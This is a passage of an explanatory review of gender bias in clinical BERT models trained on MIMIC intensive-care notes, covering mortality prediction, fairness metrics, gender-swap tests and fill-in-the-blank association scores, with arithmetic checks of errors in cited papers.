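# Gender bias in language models trained on intensive-care notes, and in their predictions of in-hospital death

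## Intensive-care notes, the models trained on them and the mortality task

An intensive-care unit (ICU) treats the sickest patients in a hospital. Nurses write notes on each shift, physicians record their findings and plans, radiologists report on scans, and a doctor writes a discharge summary of the whole stay when the patient leaves. A clinical language model is one trained wholly or partly on such text. Since 2019, researchers have used these models to estimate which patients will die in hospital and which diagnoses they have. They have also studied whether the estimates are as good for women as for men, and whether the models link particular illnesses to one gender. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, found differences of both kinds in a model they trained on notes from a single Boston hospital.

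### The notes and the databases

That hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, supplies most of the clinical notes that outside researchers can obtain. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology strips the hospital's records of identifying details and releases the records as a series of databases called MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). Researchers get access after taking a course on protecting human subjects and signing a data-use agreement.

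*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the third version of the MIMIC database, which contains the records of 38,597 adults who entered intensive care between 2001 and 2012. Their median age was 65.8 years, 55.9% were male, and 11.5% of admissions ended in death in hospital. The database includes vital signs, laboratory results, billing codes and about 2 million free-text notes of 15 types.

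Clinicians use many abbreviations in intensive-care notes, such as "pt" for patient, "yo" for year-old, "hx" for history and "htn" for hypertension. Many notes open with one short line giving the patient's age, gender and main conditions. De-identification removes names, dates, addresses and telephone numbers, but it leaves words that indicate gender, such as "he", "she", "man" and "woman".

MIMIC-IV is newer and larger than MIMIC-III, but its text is less useful for predicting in-hospital death. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), the first full description, covers 2008 to 2019. Version 3.1, released as *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), extends to 2022 and contains 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people. The companion collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), contains 331,794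 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, but no nursing or physician notes. Discharge summaries can't replace those notes because they are written after the outcome is known.

So researchers cannot rebuild the standard notes-based mortality task, in its original form, on the newer patients. Studies of death prediction on MIMIC-IV often use other inputs. *MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021), for instance, used 164 charted measurements, demographic details and other coded variables for 43,005 stays, but no notes. The two databases also cover the same hospital and overlap from 2008 to 2012, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two hospitals would be.

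### How a BERT model learns from notes

Zhang and colleagues' model, like most of the early clinical language models, is a version of BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced at Google in *BERT* (2018). The first stage of training, called pretraining, needs no labels from doctors. The training program hides some of the words in a passage, and the model uses the words on both sides of each gap to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to give the true word a higher probability. Pretraining also teaches the model to estimate whether one sentence followed another in the original text.

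When the hidden word is the blank in "82 yo ___ with a hx of prostate cancer", training raises the probability of "man", as it should. If the line ends in "heart disease" instead, and the notes describe more men than women with heart disease, training raises the probability of "man" in the same way, because the procedure does not distinguish a fact of anatomy from a pattern in which patients came to one hospital.

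Models learn a great deal from further training on the notes. *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019) reports that ordinary BERT, trained on Wikipedia and books, correctly filled 49.5% of the gaps in MIMIC-III notes, while a version trained further on the notes filled 85.7%.

Several groups built clinical BERTs at about the same time, and the models differ in where they started and what they read.

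| Model | Starting point | Notes used in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | BERT | MIMIC-III notes |
| Yuqi Si and colleagues (2019) | BERT, in two sizes | All MIMIC-III notes |
| Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* | BERT or BioBERT | All MIMIC-III notes, or discharge summaries only |
| Zhang and colleagues | SciBERT | MIMIC-III notes, without outpatient ones |

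BioBERT is a BERT with extra training on biomedical research articles, and SciBERT is a BERT that learned from scientific papers. The starting point matters for a study of bias because a model first trained on Wikipedia and novels may carry associations from them into its work on hospital notes. Sources disagree about the starting point of Huang and colleagues' model. *BERT-based Ranking for Biomedical Entity Normalization* (2019) reports that they trained it from scratch on 100,000 sampled notes, whereas Zhang and colleagues list it among the models that began from an existing BERT. Huang and colleagues write that they took BERT and pretrained it on clinical notes, which fits the second version better.

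Zhang and colleagues also hid whole words, because BERT breaks uncommon words into fragments and a single hidden fragment is easy to restore from its neighbours. They replaced the placeholders that de-identification leaves behind, such as scrambled dates, with one marker for each kind of detail.

The groups also differed on whether to pretrain a model on the notes of patients later used to test it. Huang and colleagues excluded those notes. Alsentzer and colleagues included them and judged the effect negligible. Zhang and colleagues describe pretraining on all the inpatient notes, which would include those of their test patients, though pretraining did not use the patients' outcomes as labels.

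### From 48 hours of notes to a risk score

A pretrained language model represents text as lists of numbers. To predict something about a patient, researchers train a smaller model, called a classifier, on those numbers. They call each such prediction a downstream task. One such task, in-hospital mortality prediction, uses data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to estimate whether the patient will die before discharge.

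For each patient, Zhang and colleagues collect the nursing and physician notes from the first 48 hours in the ICU, leaving out other types to avoid poor-quality text. BERT can read at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, so they cut the notes into pieces of that length. They start at the end of the 48 hours and work backwards until they have 30 pieces or run out of notes, because they reason that later notes are more informative about the outcome.

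BERT then processes each piece separately. The researchers take the numbers that represent the piece in BERT's last four layers and append the patient's age and three standard severity scores (OASIS, SAPS II and SOFA), which summarise how ill the patient was at admission. The classifier uses these to calculate a probability of death for that piece. Its inputs do not include the gender field from the patient's record, so information about gender reaches it mainly through the notes. During training, every piece is labelled with the patient's eventual outcome, so a routine note about a comfortable night is labelled "died" if the patient later died.

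BERT's own parameters stay fixed during this stage. Zhang and colleagues accepted slightly worse predictions because they wanted to examine what the model had learned in pretraining, which further training would have altered.

The patient now has up to 30 probabilities and needs one. Zhang and colleagues combined them with a formula from Huang and colleagues, who had devised it to predict readmission:

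risk = (max + mean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

Here max and mean are the highest and the average of the piece probabilities, n is the number of pieces, and c is a constant that the researchers tune for each task on a separate set of patients. The result is a weighted average of max and mean, with more weight on the mean as n grows. Huang and colleagues included the maximum because many pieces contain nothing relevant and would dilute a relevant one in a plain average. They also included the mean because a single piece can score high by accident. In their readmission task, the formula beat the plain average by 3 to 8%.

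If c is 10 and a patient has ten pieces, nine with a probability of 0.05 and one with 0.80, the mean is 0.125, the maximum and mean have equal weight, and the risk is 0.46. If the patient instead has thirty pieces, 29 with a probability of 0.05 and one with 0.80, the mean falls to 0.075, its weight rises to three quarters, and the risk drops to 0.26. The score therefore depends on the length of the notes as well as their content, and the same alarming passage raises the risk less in a longer file.

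Finally, a cut-off turns the predicted risk into a yes-or-no prediction of death. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off that best balanced missed deaths against false alarms on their validation patients. In about 87% of pairs of test patients where one died and one survived, the one who died had the higher risk score.

Mortality is one of their 57 downstream tasks. The other 56 concern diagnoses. They predicted 25 groups of diseases and three broad categories (any acute, any chronic, any disease), once from all the notes, including discharge summaries, and once from the first note alone. The labels are based on codes that the hospital's billing department assigns after the stay, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these codes may contain errors or biases of their own. Whether a patient died is much less open to such errors and biases, which is one reason to give the mortality task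 particular attention.

### Who is in the mortality cohort

The mortality cohort has 15,892 stays. Men account for 55.3% of them, 80.9% of the patients are white, 83.3% speak English, and 13.21% died in hospital. That last figure is the base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome. A study of gender needs separate base rates for men and women. Zhang and colleagues give these in an appendix table as 13.62% for men and 12.89% for women, but the two columns appear to be swapped.

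The table's totals show that its death rates for men and women are in the wrong columns. The cohort of 15,892 is 55.32% male, so it has about 8,791 men and 7,101 women. If 13.62% of the men and 12.89% of the women died, there were 1,197 and 915 deaths, a total of 2,112, or 13.29% of the cohort. The table gives 13.21%. Swapping the rates gives 1,133 deaths among men and 967 among women, a total of 2,100, which matches the table's 13.21%.

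Twelve deaths are a small margin, but the figures for coronary atherosclerosis, the narrowing of the heart's arteries, differ more between the genders and show that the table has men and women swapped. It lists the diagnosis for 25.80% of men and 38.03% of women, in a group of 30,598 that is 56.07% male. Those figures give an overall rate of 31.17%, but the published overall rate is 32.66%. Swapping them gives 32.66%.

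The arithmetic shows that the larger group has the lower death rate and the higher rate of atherosclerosis, but not whether that group is men or women. Men outnumber women in MIMIC-III as a whole, and Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that heart disease is more common among its men. The corrected base rates for death are therefore 13.62% for women and 12.89% for men. The paper's comparisons of error rates use the model's predictions, not this table, so the mistake need not affect them.

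A difference of 0.73 percentage points is small, and could arise because men and women were distributed differently across unit types. In Johnson and colleagues' breakdown of MIMIC-III, men make up 65.5% of patients in the cardiac surgery recovery unit, where 4.6% of admissions ended in death, but 51.6% in the medical ICU, where 14.5% did. If men and women had died at the same rate within each unit, the death rate across the database would still have been about 12.0% for women and 11.2% for men.

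### What the gender field records

Every comparison in these studies sorts patients by a one-letter field in the record, which the sources define differently. MIMIC's online documentation defines it as the patient's "genotypical sex", which would imply that the patient's chromosomes were known. The 2023 paper on MIMIC-IV calls it "administrative gender", the entry a hospital keeps for purposes such as billing. The second description is more plausible, since neither database paper mentions genetic testing as a source for the field.

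MIMIC-IV's gender field allows only two values, female and male. Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* lists 191,984 female and 172,643 male patients, who together make up all 364,627 people in the database. The field is in a table for facts that stay the same throughout a patient's life, so it cannot record a change of gender.

Albert and Delano (2022) explain in *Sex Trouble* that a gender field limited to M or F may hold the sex assigned at birth, the administrative entry or the gender with which the patient identifies, depending on the hospital and the year. Some transgender patients had their entry changed in the hope of more respectful treatment, and others did not or could not. Intersex and non-binary patients are also recorded as M or F. Albert and Delano found no machine-learning paper on health records that discussed how the hospital had gathered the field or what it meant.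 Studies of gender bias in ICU models therefore compare patients recorded as male with patients recorded as female, and they have no results for anyone whom the field misdescribes.

### How narrow the evidence is

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (2024), Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues searched six scholarly databases and three search engines in October 2023 and found 355 papers. Only 24 applied a language-processing method to patient data for a clinical purpose and assessed its fairness. All 24 used data from hospitals in the United States. MIMIC and datasets derived from it made up most of the publicly available free text, and the search turned up few public English-language alternatives. Most of the 24 studies did not report how patients were assigned to groups, a problem Albert and Delano also raised. Few gave reasons for their choice of fairness measure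 or repair method.

The reliance on one hospital matters because care differs between institutions, as Alsentzer and colleagues noted about their own models, and the notes presumably differ too. Some of the 24 studies had private records from other American hospitals, but outside teams cannot rerun those analyses.

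## How a gender gap in predictions is measured

A cut-off turns each patient's predicted risk of death into a yes-or-no flag. Researchers can compare these flags between women and men in several ways, which often give different results. For example, a model can flag the same share of women and men but miss a larger share of the women who die than of the men who die.

### Three gaps from one table

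Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 men, of whom 120 die, and 1,000 women, of whom 140 die.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Died, flagged (true positives, TP) | 72 | 70 |
| Died, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 48 | 70 |
| Survived, flagged (false positives, FP) | 88 | 86 |
| Survived, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 792 | 774 |

Zhang and colleagues calculate three quantities for each group, where N is the number of patients in it:

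share flagged = (TP + FP) / N

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Each gap is the women's figure minus the men's.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (parity gap) | 16.0% | 15.6% | −0.4 points |
| Recall gap | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Specificity gap | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The model fails to flag 70 women and 48 men who die. If its recall were as high for women as for men, it would have flagged 14 more of those women. The parity gap is still close to zero because more women than men die, but the model flags a smaller share of the women who die.

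The parity gap does not depend on who died, so a model that flagged 160 men and 156 women at random would have the same gap. The recall gap is calculated only from patients who died, so a model that flagged everyone would have a recall gap of zero. The specificity gap is calculated only from survivors.

Calculating the recall and specificity gaps also assumes that the recorded outcome is correct, which is riskier for a diagnosis than for death. If no doctor diagnosed a woman's heart disease and the model misses it too, she counts as a true negative.

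### Why recall comes first, and when equal flagging is wrong

Zhang and colleagues prioritize the recall gap because they expect hospitals to use such models as diagnostic tools, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm. They also point out that a useless classifier that never flags anyone has perfect specificity for both genders, and so a specificity gap of zero.

The useless classifier also has a recall gap of zero, because its recall is 0% for both women and men, so the example proves less than it seems to. Its failure is visible only in the recall figures themselves, which is a reason to report them next to the gap.

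The clinical argument is better, but it depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag brings a senior doctor to the bedside, a missed death is worse than a needless visit. If it prompts a discussion about stopping treatment, a false alarm may be the worse error, and specificity should come first. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, makes a similar distinction for scores that predict reoffending, which some courts use to set harsher penalties and other programmes use to decide who gets help.

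Zhang and colleagues report the parity gap mainly for comparison with other fields, and they warn that pursuing equal flagging rates in healthcare may create bias elsewhere. For example, once the transposed columns are corrected, 38.03% of men and 25.80% of women in their data have coronary atherosclerosis, so a perfect model would have a parity gap of 12 points. If the model had to flag 32% of each group, then for every 1,000 men and 1,000 women it would miss at least 60 of the 380 men with the disease and wrongly flag at least 62 women.

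Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, reject parity for this reason. Using MIMIC-III, they look for equal recall and equal specificity together, a condition called equalized odds. The choice between parity and equalized odds matters less for predicting death, because the death rates for women and men differ by less than a percentage point.

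### The cut-off

The parity, recall and specificity gaps all depend on the cut-off. If a hospital sets it so low that the model flags everyone, or so high that it flags no one, all three gaps are zero. At cut-offs in between, the gaps can grow, shrink or change direction.

Zhang and colleagues chose each cut-off by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × PPV × recall / (PPV + recall)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. In the invented table it is about 45% for both men (72 of 160) and women (70 of 156). F1 gives PPV and recall equal weight, so it poorly suits someone who thinks a missed case is worse than a false alarm. That person would choose a lower cut-off.

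The choice of cut-off can make a large difference. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of which emergency patients a hospital will admit, gives 0.349 as the cut-off with the best F1 score and 0.20 as a more cautious one. At 0.20, the model identifies 92.4% of the patients who are admitted, but correctly predicts that the others won't be admitted only 44.1% of the time. A recall gap measured at one of these cut-offs is a poor guide to the gap at the other.

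### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration by gender is a common measure that needs no cut-off. It compares predicted risk with actual deaths, separately for women and men. If the model is well calibrated for both, 20% of the women it gives a 20% risk of death will die, as will 20% of the men it gives that risk. If 30% of those women die, the model understates their risk, and a doctor who trusts the prediction will think they are safer than they are.

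A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. A model that gave every woman the average risk for women, and every man the average risk for men, would be perfectly calibrated but could not identify which women or which men were more likely to die.

AUROC by gender measures how well the model ranks patients of the same gender by risk. For women, it is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen woman who survived. Because it compares women only with other women, it cannot show whether the model underestimates the risk for all of them. Halving every woman's predicted risk would leave their order and AUROC unchanged, but fewer women would reach the cut-off.

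*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026), a study of death within 30 days among MIMIC-IV intensive-care patients, includes an audit in which AUROC and calibration gave different results. The audit flagged groups whose AUROC fell more than 0.03 below the overall 0.897. No racial group was flagged, but two had calibration errors above 0.02, so the researchers recommended recalibrating the model before use. Differences between the sexes were modest.

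AUROC can also be high while recall is low. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making a MIMIC-IV death predictor fairer, all at a cut-off of 0.5. Reweighting, which changes how much each training patient counts, produced high accuracy, a high AUROC and almost no false alarms. But its median recall across ethnic groups was only about 15% to 45%, against roughly 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods.

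Comparing patients by gender alone also averages over every other difference between them. In one of Al Noman and colleagues' models, recall was 94.4% for Black women insured through Medicare and 40% for Black women in the "other" insurance category, although the second figure is based on only five deaths.

### Why the measures cannot all agree

Chouldechova showed that four of these quantities are tied together:

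FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × recall

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, which equals 1 minus specificity, and p is the base rate.

The figures for men in the invented table show where the formula comes from. Of 1,000 men, 120 die, and the model flags 72 of them (60%). With a PPV of 45%, there are 55 wrong flags for every 45 right ones, so the 72 right flags come with 88 wrong ones. Those 88 are 10% of the 880 survivors.

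If PPV and recall are the same for women and men, everything on the right-hand side is equal except p/(1−p). So if the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too, however well the model is tuned, unless its flags are always right.

Equal PPV resembles calibration, because it means that a flag carries the same risk for a woman as for a man. But Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can still have unequal PPV at a given cut-off, since flagged patients in one group may score further above it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They showed that a score can meet three conditions together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: calibration in each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal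 average scores across groups for those who do not.

This matters more when the base rates are further apart. The table below assumes a PPV of 0.45 and a recall of 0.55 for both genders.

| Outcome | Group | Base rate | p/(1−p) | Forced FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Women | 13.62% | 0.158 | 10.6% |
| Death in hospital | Men | 12.89% | 0.148 | 9.9% |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | Women | 25.80% | 0.348 | 23.4% |
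| Coronary atherosclerosis | Men | 38.03% | 0.614 | 41.3% |

For death, the forced gap is about 0.65 points. In Chen and colleagues' test set for this task, which has 1,415 women, that would mean about eight extra false alarms among the women who survive. For coronary disease, the forced gap is almost 18 points.

The coronary figures are those of a poor classifier, since a recall of 55% with a false-positive rate of 41% is not much better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues' model ranks patients well on this diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.87. If PPV and recall were both 0.75, the forced false-positive rates would be 15.3% for men and 8.7% for women. The gap would shrink to 6.6 points, still far larger than the gap for death, which would shrink to about a quarter of a point.

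Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that people have overestimated the practical importance of the impossibility result, because hardly anyone needs exact equality. If a difference of a few points is acceptable, many models can have nearly equal recall, false-positive rate and PPV across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. They support this with experiments on five real datasets.

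Their argument works for coronary disease if the model is good. If differences of up to five points are allowed, the better classifier can have a positive predictive value of 77% and a recall of 73% for men, and 72% and 77% for women. Its false-positive rates are then 13.4% for men and 10.4% for women, so all three gaps are within the limit. With the same adjustment, the poor classifier still has a false-positive gap of more than nine points.

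So the impossibility result matters little for gender and death in these data, but much more for diagnoses such as coronary disease, especially when the model is weak. A ten-point recall gap in predictions of death, like the one in the invented table, needs another explanation.

### When accurate scores produce unequal errors

A gap in recall or false-positive rate may arise because risk is spread differently among women and men. For example, 200 men might each have a 15% risk of death, while 100 women have a 5% risk and another 100 have a 25% risk. Thirty people would be expected to die in each group. With a cut-off of 20%, a model that predicts every risk exactly would flag none of the men and the 100 higher-risk women. Its recall would be 0% for men and 83% for women, and its false-positive rate would be 0% for men and 44% for women, even though every score is correct and the base rates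 are equal.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) makes the same point with two simulated populations that have equal average risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) goes further, concluding that differences in error rates reflect the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

That conclusion does not always hold for hospital notes, because the spread of scores depends partly on what the notes contain. The men in the example may really differ in risk, and the model may give them all 15% because their notes contain too little information to tell them apart. The scores would still be calibrated, but the men would be worse served, and better notes could help them. An error gap alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the men all have the same risk.

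Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model for the available data can have different recall and false-positive rates for two groups. They consider six ways in which the groups can differ, and the best model is guaranteed to have equal rates in only one. In that case, the groups have different base rates, but patients with the disease look the same in both groups, as do patients without it, and the model does not use group membership.

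They suggest keeping comparisons between groups but adding a check on whether gender still helps predict the outcome once the score is known. They also suggest reweighting the patients so that the two groups have a similar mix of characteristics before comparing errors. Both methods can fail if the way patients entered the data was biased, and an intensive-care database contains only people whom doctors chose to admit.

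### Group measures and gender swaps

All the measures so far compare predictions for different people. In a gender swap, researchers instead compare the model's predictions for a patient's record and for a copy in which only the words that mark gender have changed. If the two predictions are the same, the model is invariant under the swap.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, developed a test of this kind for software that detects abusive comments. One such classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2% likely. They call a classifier fair in this sense if

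|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every altered copy x′, where f is the predicted probability and ε is a small tolerance. They point out that a classifier can satisfy this condition and fail equalized odds completely, or the reverse.

A model can have no recall gap even if its predictions depend on gender. Suppose 40 men and 40 women die in intensive care, and half of each group are heart patients and half are lung patients. The model flags 10 men of each kind. The word "woman" lowers its estimated risk of death for heart patients and raises it for lung patients, so it flags 5 women with heart disease and 15 with lung disease. Recall is 50% for both genders, so the recall gap is zero. But if researchers changed "woman" to "man" in the women's notes, 5 heart patients would gain a flag and 5 lung patients would lose one, changing a quarter of the predictions for women.

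The opposite failure can occur in a model that ignores gender words and relies on one typical description of a heart attack. Swapping the gender words in a note won't change its prediction. But if the notes of women with heart attacks use that description less often than men's do, the model will still miss a larger share of the women.

The first pattern also occurs in real models. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on emergency triage. The model had a parity gap of 2.4 points and a calibration gap of 1.3 points, but it changed 12% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and first name.

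A model is sometimes right to change its prediction when the gender in a note is swapped. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs that should not get the same answer, and they warn that forcing equality on them can harm the more vulnerable group. Medicine has many such pairs. For example, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman and low for a man, so a good model might reasonably respond to the swap. A swap also tests only the model's response to the words that were changed. Women's notes may differ from men's in many other ways, which the swap leaves in place.

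### What clinical studies report

Many clinical studies use none of these measures. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 prominent papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness metric. Of the cardiovascular papers, 26% had separate models for each sex, as did 9% of the COVID-19 papers, but separate models can still make more errors for one sex.

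Research on language models rarely addresses group fairness either. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (2026) covers 201 papers from 2019 to 2024, and five of them mention it.

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), a review of work published between 2014 and 2024, found dozens of fairness metrics. It criticises the field for relying too heavily on metrics that depend on a cut-off, such as the parity, recall and specificity gaps.

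## Fill-in-the-blank tests of what the models associate with men and women

A fill-in-the-blank test examines the pretrained language model before anyone builds a classifier on it, whereas error gaps and gender swaps both start from a prediction about a patient. The researcher gives the model a sentence about an illness with the gender word left out, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to male and female words.

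### Scoring one blank

A raw comparison would mislead, because a model may favour "he" over "she" in almost any sentence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score that removes this general preference. One of the templates that Zhang and colleagues later used is "___ pt is dnr", where "dnr" means "do not resuscitate", an instruction not to restart a patient's heart if it stops. With invented probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

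1. Hide only the gender word ("___ pt is dnr"). Suppose the model gives "male" a probability of 1.0% and "female" 0.4%.
2. Hide the medical term as well ("___ pt is ___"). Suppose the model now gives "male" 2.0% and "female" 1.6%. These are the baseline.
3. Divide each probability by its baseline and take the logarithm. The result is ln(1.0/2.0) = −0.693 for "male" and ln(0.4/1.6) = −1.386 for "female".
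4. Subtract the female figure from the male one, which gives 0.693.

Both figures in step 3 are negative because "dnr" made both gender words less likely, but it reduced the probability of "female" by a larger factor. The difference of 0.693 means the odds of "male" against "female" doubled, from 1.25:1 to 2.5:1.

Kurita and colleagues reserve the name "log probability bias score" for the difference in step 4, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the separate male and female figures in step 3.

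Zhang and colleagues say they use Kurita's method, but their printed pseudocode describes a different calculation. Its baseline keeps the medical term and hides only the gender word, and its second probability comes from a sentence in which the gender word is visible. BERT usually gives a word it can see a probability close to 1, so almost every score calculated that way would be positive. Nine of the 16 scores they report for their clinical model are negative, so they probably calculated the baseline as Kurita did and misprinted the procedure.

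### Eight topics, before and after the notes

Zhang and colleagues chose topics in which health researchers had already found unequal treatment. They wrote 47,784 templates on these topics in the style of real notes, varying details such as the abbreviations, and ran the templates through SciBERT and the clinical model they had built from it.

In SciBERT, female words scored higher in seven of the eight topics, but the difference was statistically significant only for heart disease and mental illness. After pretraining on the notes, male words scored significantly higher in seven topics. The exception was analgesics (painkillers), with a p-value of 0.48 in the poster by Zhang and colleagues.

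The table shows the clinical model's scores. The last column, which is not from the paper, is a rough estimate of the difference that would appear if the model had only copied the proportions of men and women in the records.

| Topic | Templates | Men among patients with the topic in their notes | Male score | Female score | Male minus female | Expected from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
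| Heart disease | 18,000 | 58.7% | 0.264 | −0.352 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Hypertension | 10,800 | 55.8% | 0.440 | −0.402 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Mental illness | 9,000 | 48.4% | 0.084 | −0.263 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Diabetes | 3,600 | 56.3% | 0.205 | −0.865 | 1.07 | 0.02 |
| HIV | 3,600 | 64.6% | 0.616 | −1.247 | 1.86 | 0.36 |
| Addiction | 2,048 | 57.4% | 0.021 | −0.515 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Analgesics | 480 | 56.9% | −0.077 | 0.105 | −0.18 | 0.04 |
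| "Do not resuscitate" | 256 | 51.9% | −0.636 | −1.357 | 0.72 | −0.16 |

The rise from two significant topics to seven is weaker evidence than it looks, because significance depends partly on the number of templates. In SciBERT, a difference of 0.83 in favour of female words was not significant for analgesics, which had 480 templates, while a difference of 0.13 was significant for heart disease, which had 18,000. Templates that differ only in an abbreviation are also nearly identical. A small p-value therefore shows that the difference is consistent across wordings in one trained model, and a second training run might give a different result.

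The size of the change is better evidence. For HIV, SciBERT favoured female words by 0.19, while the clinical model favoured male words by 1.86, which multiplies the odds of a male word by more than six.

### Whether the model only copies the notes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to the notes, where men are the majority of patients for almost every topic. That explains the direction of most of the differences but not their size.

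The baseline should already absorb the male majority. Men make up 55.9% of the adults in MIMIC-III, so a model that copied the notes would favour male words even with the medical term hidden. The score should then move only when men's share of a condition differs from their share of all patients:

expected difference = ln [(men with the condition / women with it) ÷ (all men / all women)]

For hypertension the two shares are almost identical, so the expected difference is zero, but the reported difference is 0.84. For mental illness and "do not resuscitate", men's share is below 55.9%, so a copying model would lean towards female words, but the clinical model leans towards male words on both. The result for mental illness is the harder of the two to explain by copying, since 51.6% of those patients are women.

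The estimate is rough because Zhang and colleagues average logarithms over many words and templates, and they count patients by searching discharge notes for terms, so "no history of diabetes" would count as diabetes. The baseline may also be closer to neutral than the records are, because a sentence with two blanks gives the model little context. But even with a perfectly neutral baseline, a model that copied the patient counts would show a difference of 0.23 for hypertension and 0.60 for HIV, and the reported differences would still be larger in all seven topics that lean male. The model seems to have learned a stronger link between illness and men from the notes than the patient counts justify.

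Whether such a link counts as bias depends on the standard of comparison. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) argues that any bias measure must state one, such as equal association, conditions in society or the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues use the general population, where men and women have hypertension about equally often, and conclude that the model learned an unwanted association. The rates are also similar in the hospital's diagnosis codes, where 42.4% of women and 40.0% of men have essential hypertension once the transposed columns in their appendix are corrected. Men outnumber women among the hypertensive patients only because they outnumber women in the database.

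The score also depends on the sentences used. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) applied the same method to BERT and, on one association test, got 0.09 with template sentences and 0.20 with Reddit comments.

### Predicting words from a patient's race and gender

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reversed the test on the ClinicalBERT of Alsentzer and colleagues. The sentence gives the patient's race and gender, and the blank is a word about the patient's behaviour, as in "The black female patient remained ___ during the physical examination." Soetan took 98 sentences from MIMIC-III notes, inserted each of eight race-gender descriptions, and compared seven of them with "white male".

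The model gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black men and Black women than for white men. Soetan checked whether such differences matched word frequencies in the notes. "Refused", for example, appears 15.38 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.75 times in white patients', but the model made it less likely for Black women. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings went in the opposite direction from the word frequencies, and concludes that most of the bias came from the model and not from its training data.

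The figure of 32 appears to be a counting error. One appendix table compares the model with the notes for 12 pairs of word and racial group, and the two disagree on 7. Another table compares them for 8 pairs, and they disagree on 7. Counting the first table twice gives 21 of 32 and reproduces the published subtotals for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. Three of the four words in that table have no significant result anywhere in the paper.

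Soetan also reports 17 significant tests, which matches the listed results. Of the 16 that can be compared with the word frequencies, 13 go in the opposite direction, so the corrected count supports Soetan's claim more strongly than the published count does.

Soetan's word frequencies are the weak point because they seem to come from a tiny sample of MIMIC-III's 2 million notes. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, as would happen if each word occurred only a few times in about 2,100 words of text. The rates for Hispanic patients fit a sample of about 2,400 words. "Agitated" appears to occur once in the Hispanic sample, and a second occurrence would have reversed the comparison for that word.

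Soetan calls the reversals "bias amplification". The term usually means that a model exaggerates a pattern in its data, but a reversal contradicts the pattern. Soetan acknowledges that mismatches could also arise because the frequencies ignore context or because phrases like "white male patient" may be rare in real notes.

The audit provides little evidence about gender alone. It splits word frequencies by race only, and just one significant test compares women with men of the same race. In that test, the model gave "refused" a lower probability for white women than for white men (p = 0.043). Soetan writes that all 17 results survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing. But the largest p-value is 0.050, which can survive at the 5% level only if the correction left out every test that was not significant. The six words about patients' agency alone involve 42 tests, and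 the result for white women would no longer be significant after a correction across all the tests.

### Predicting a diagnosis from gender

Kim, Kim and Johnson (2023), in *Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models*, also stated the gender in the sentence but left the diagnosis blank, as in "A woman is diagnosed with ___". They used ten such prompts and scored how similar the most likely diagnoses were for women and men, where 1 means the two lists are identical.

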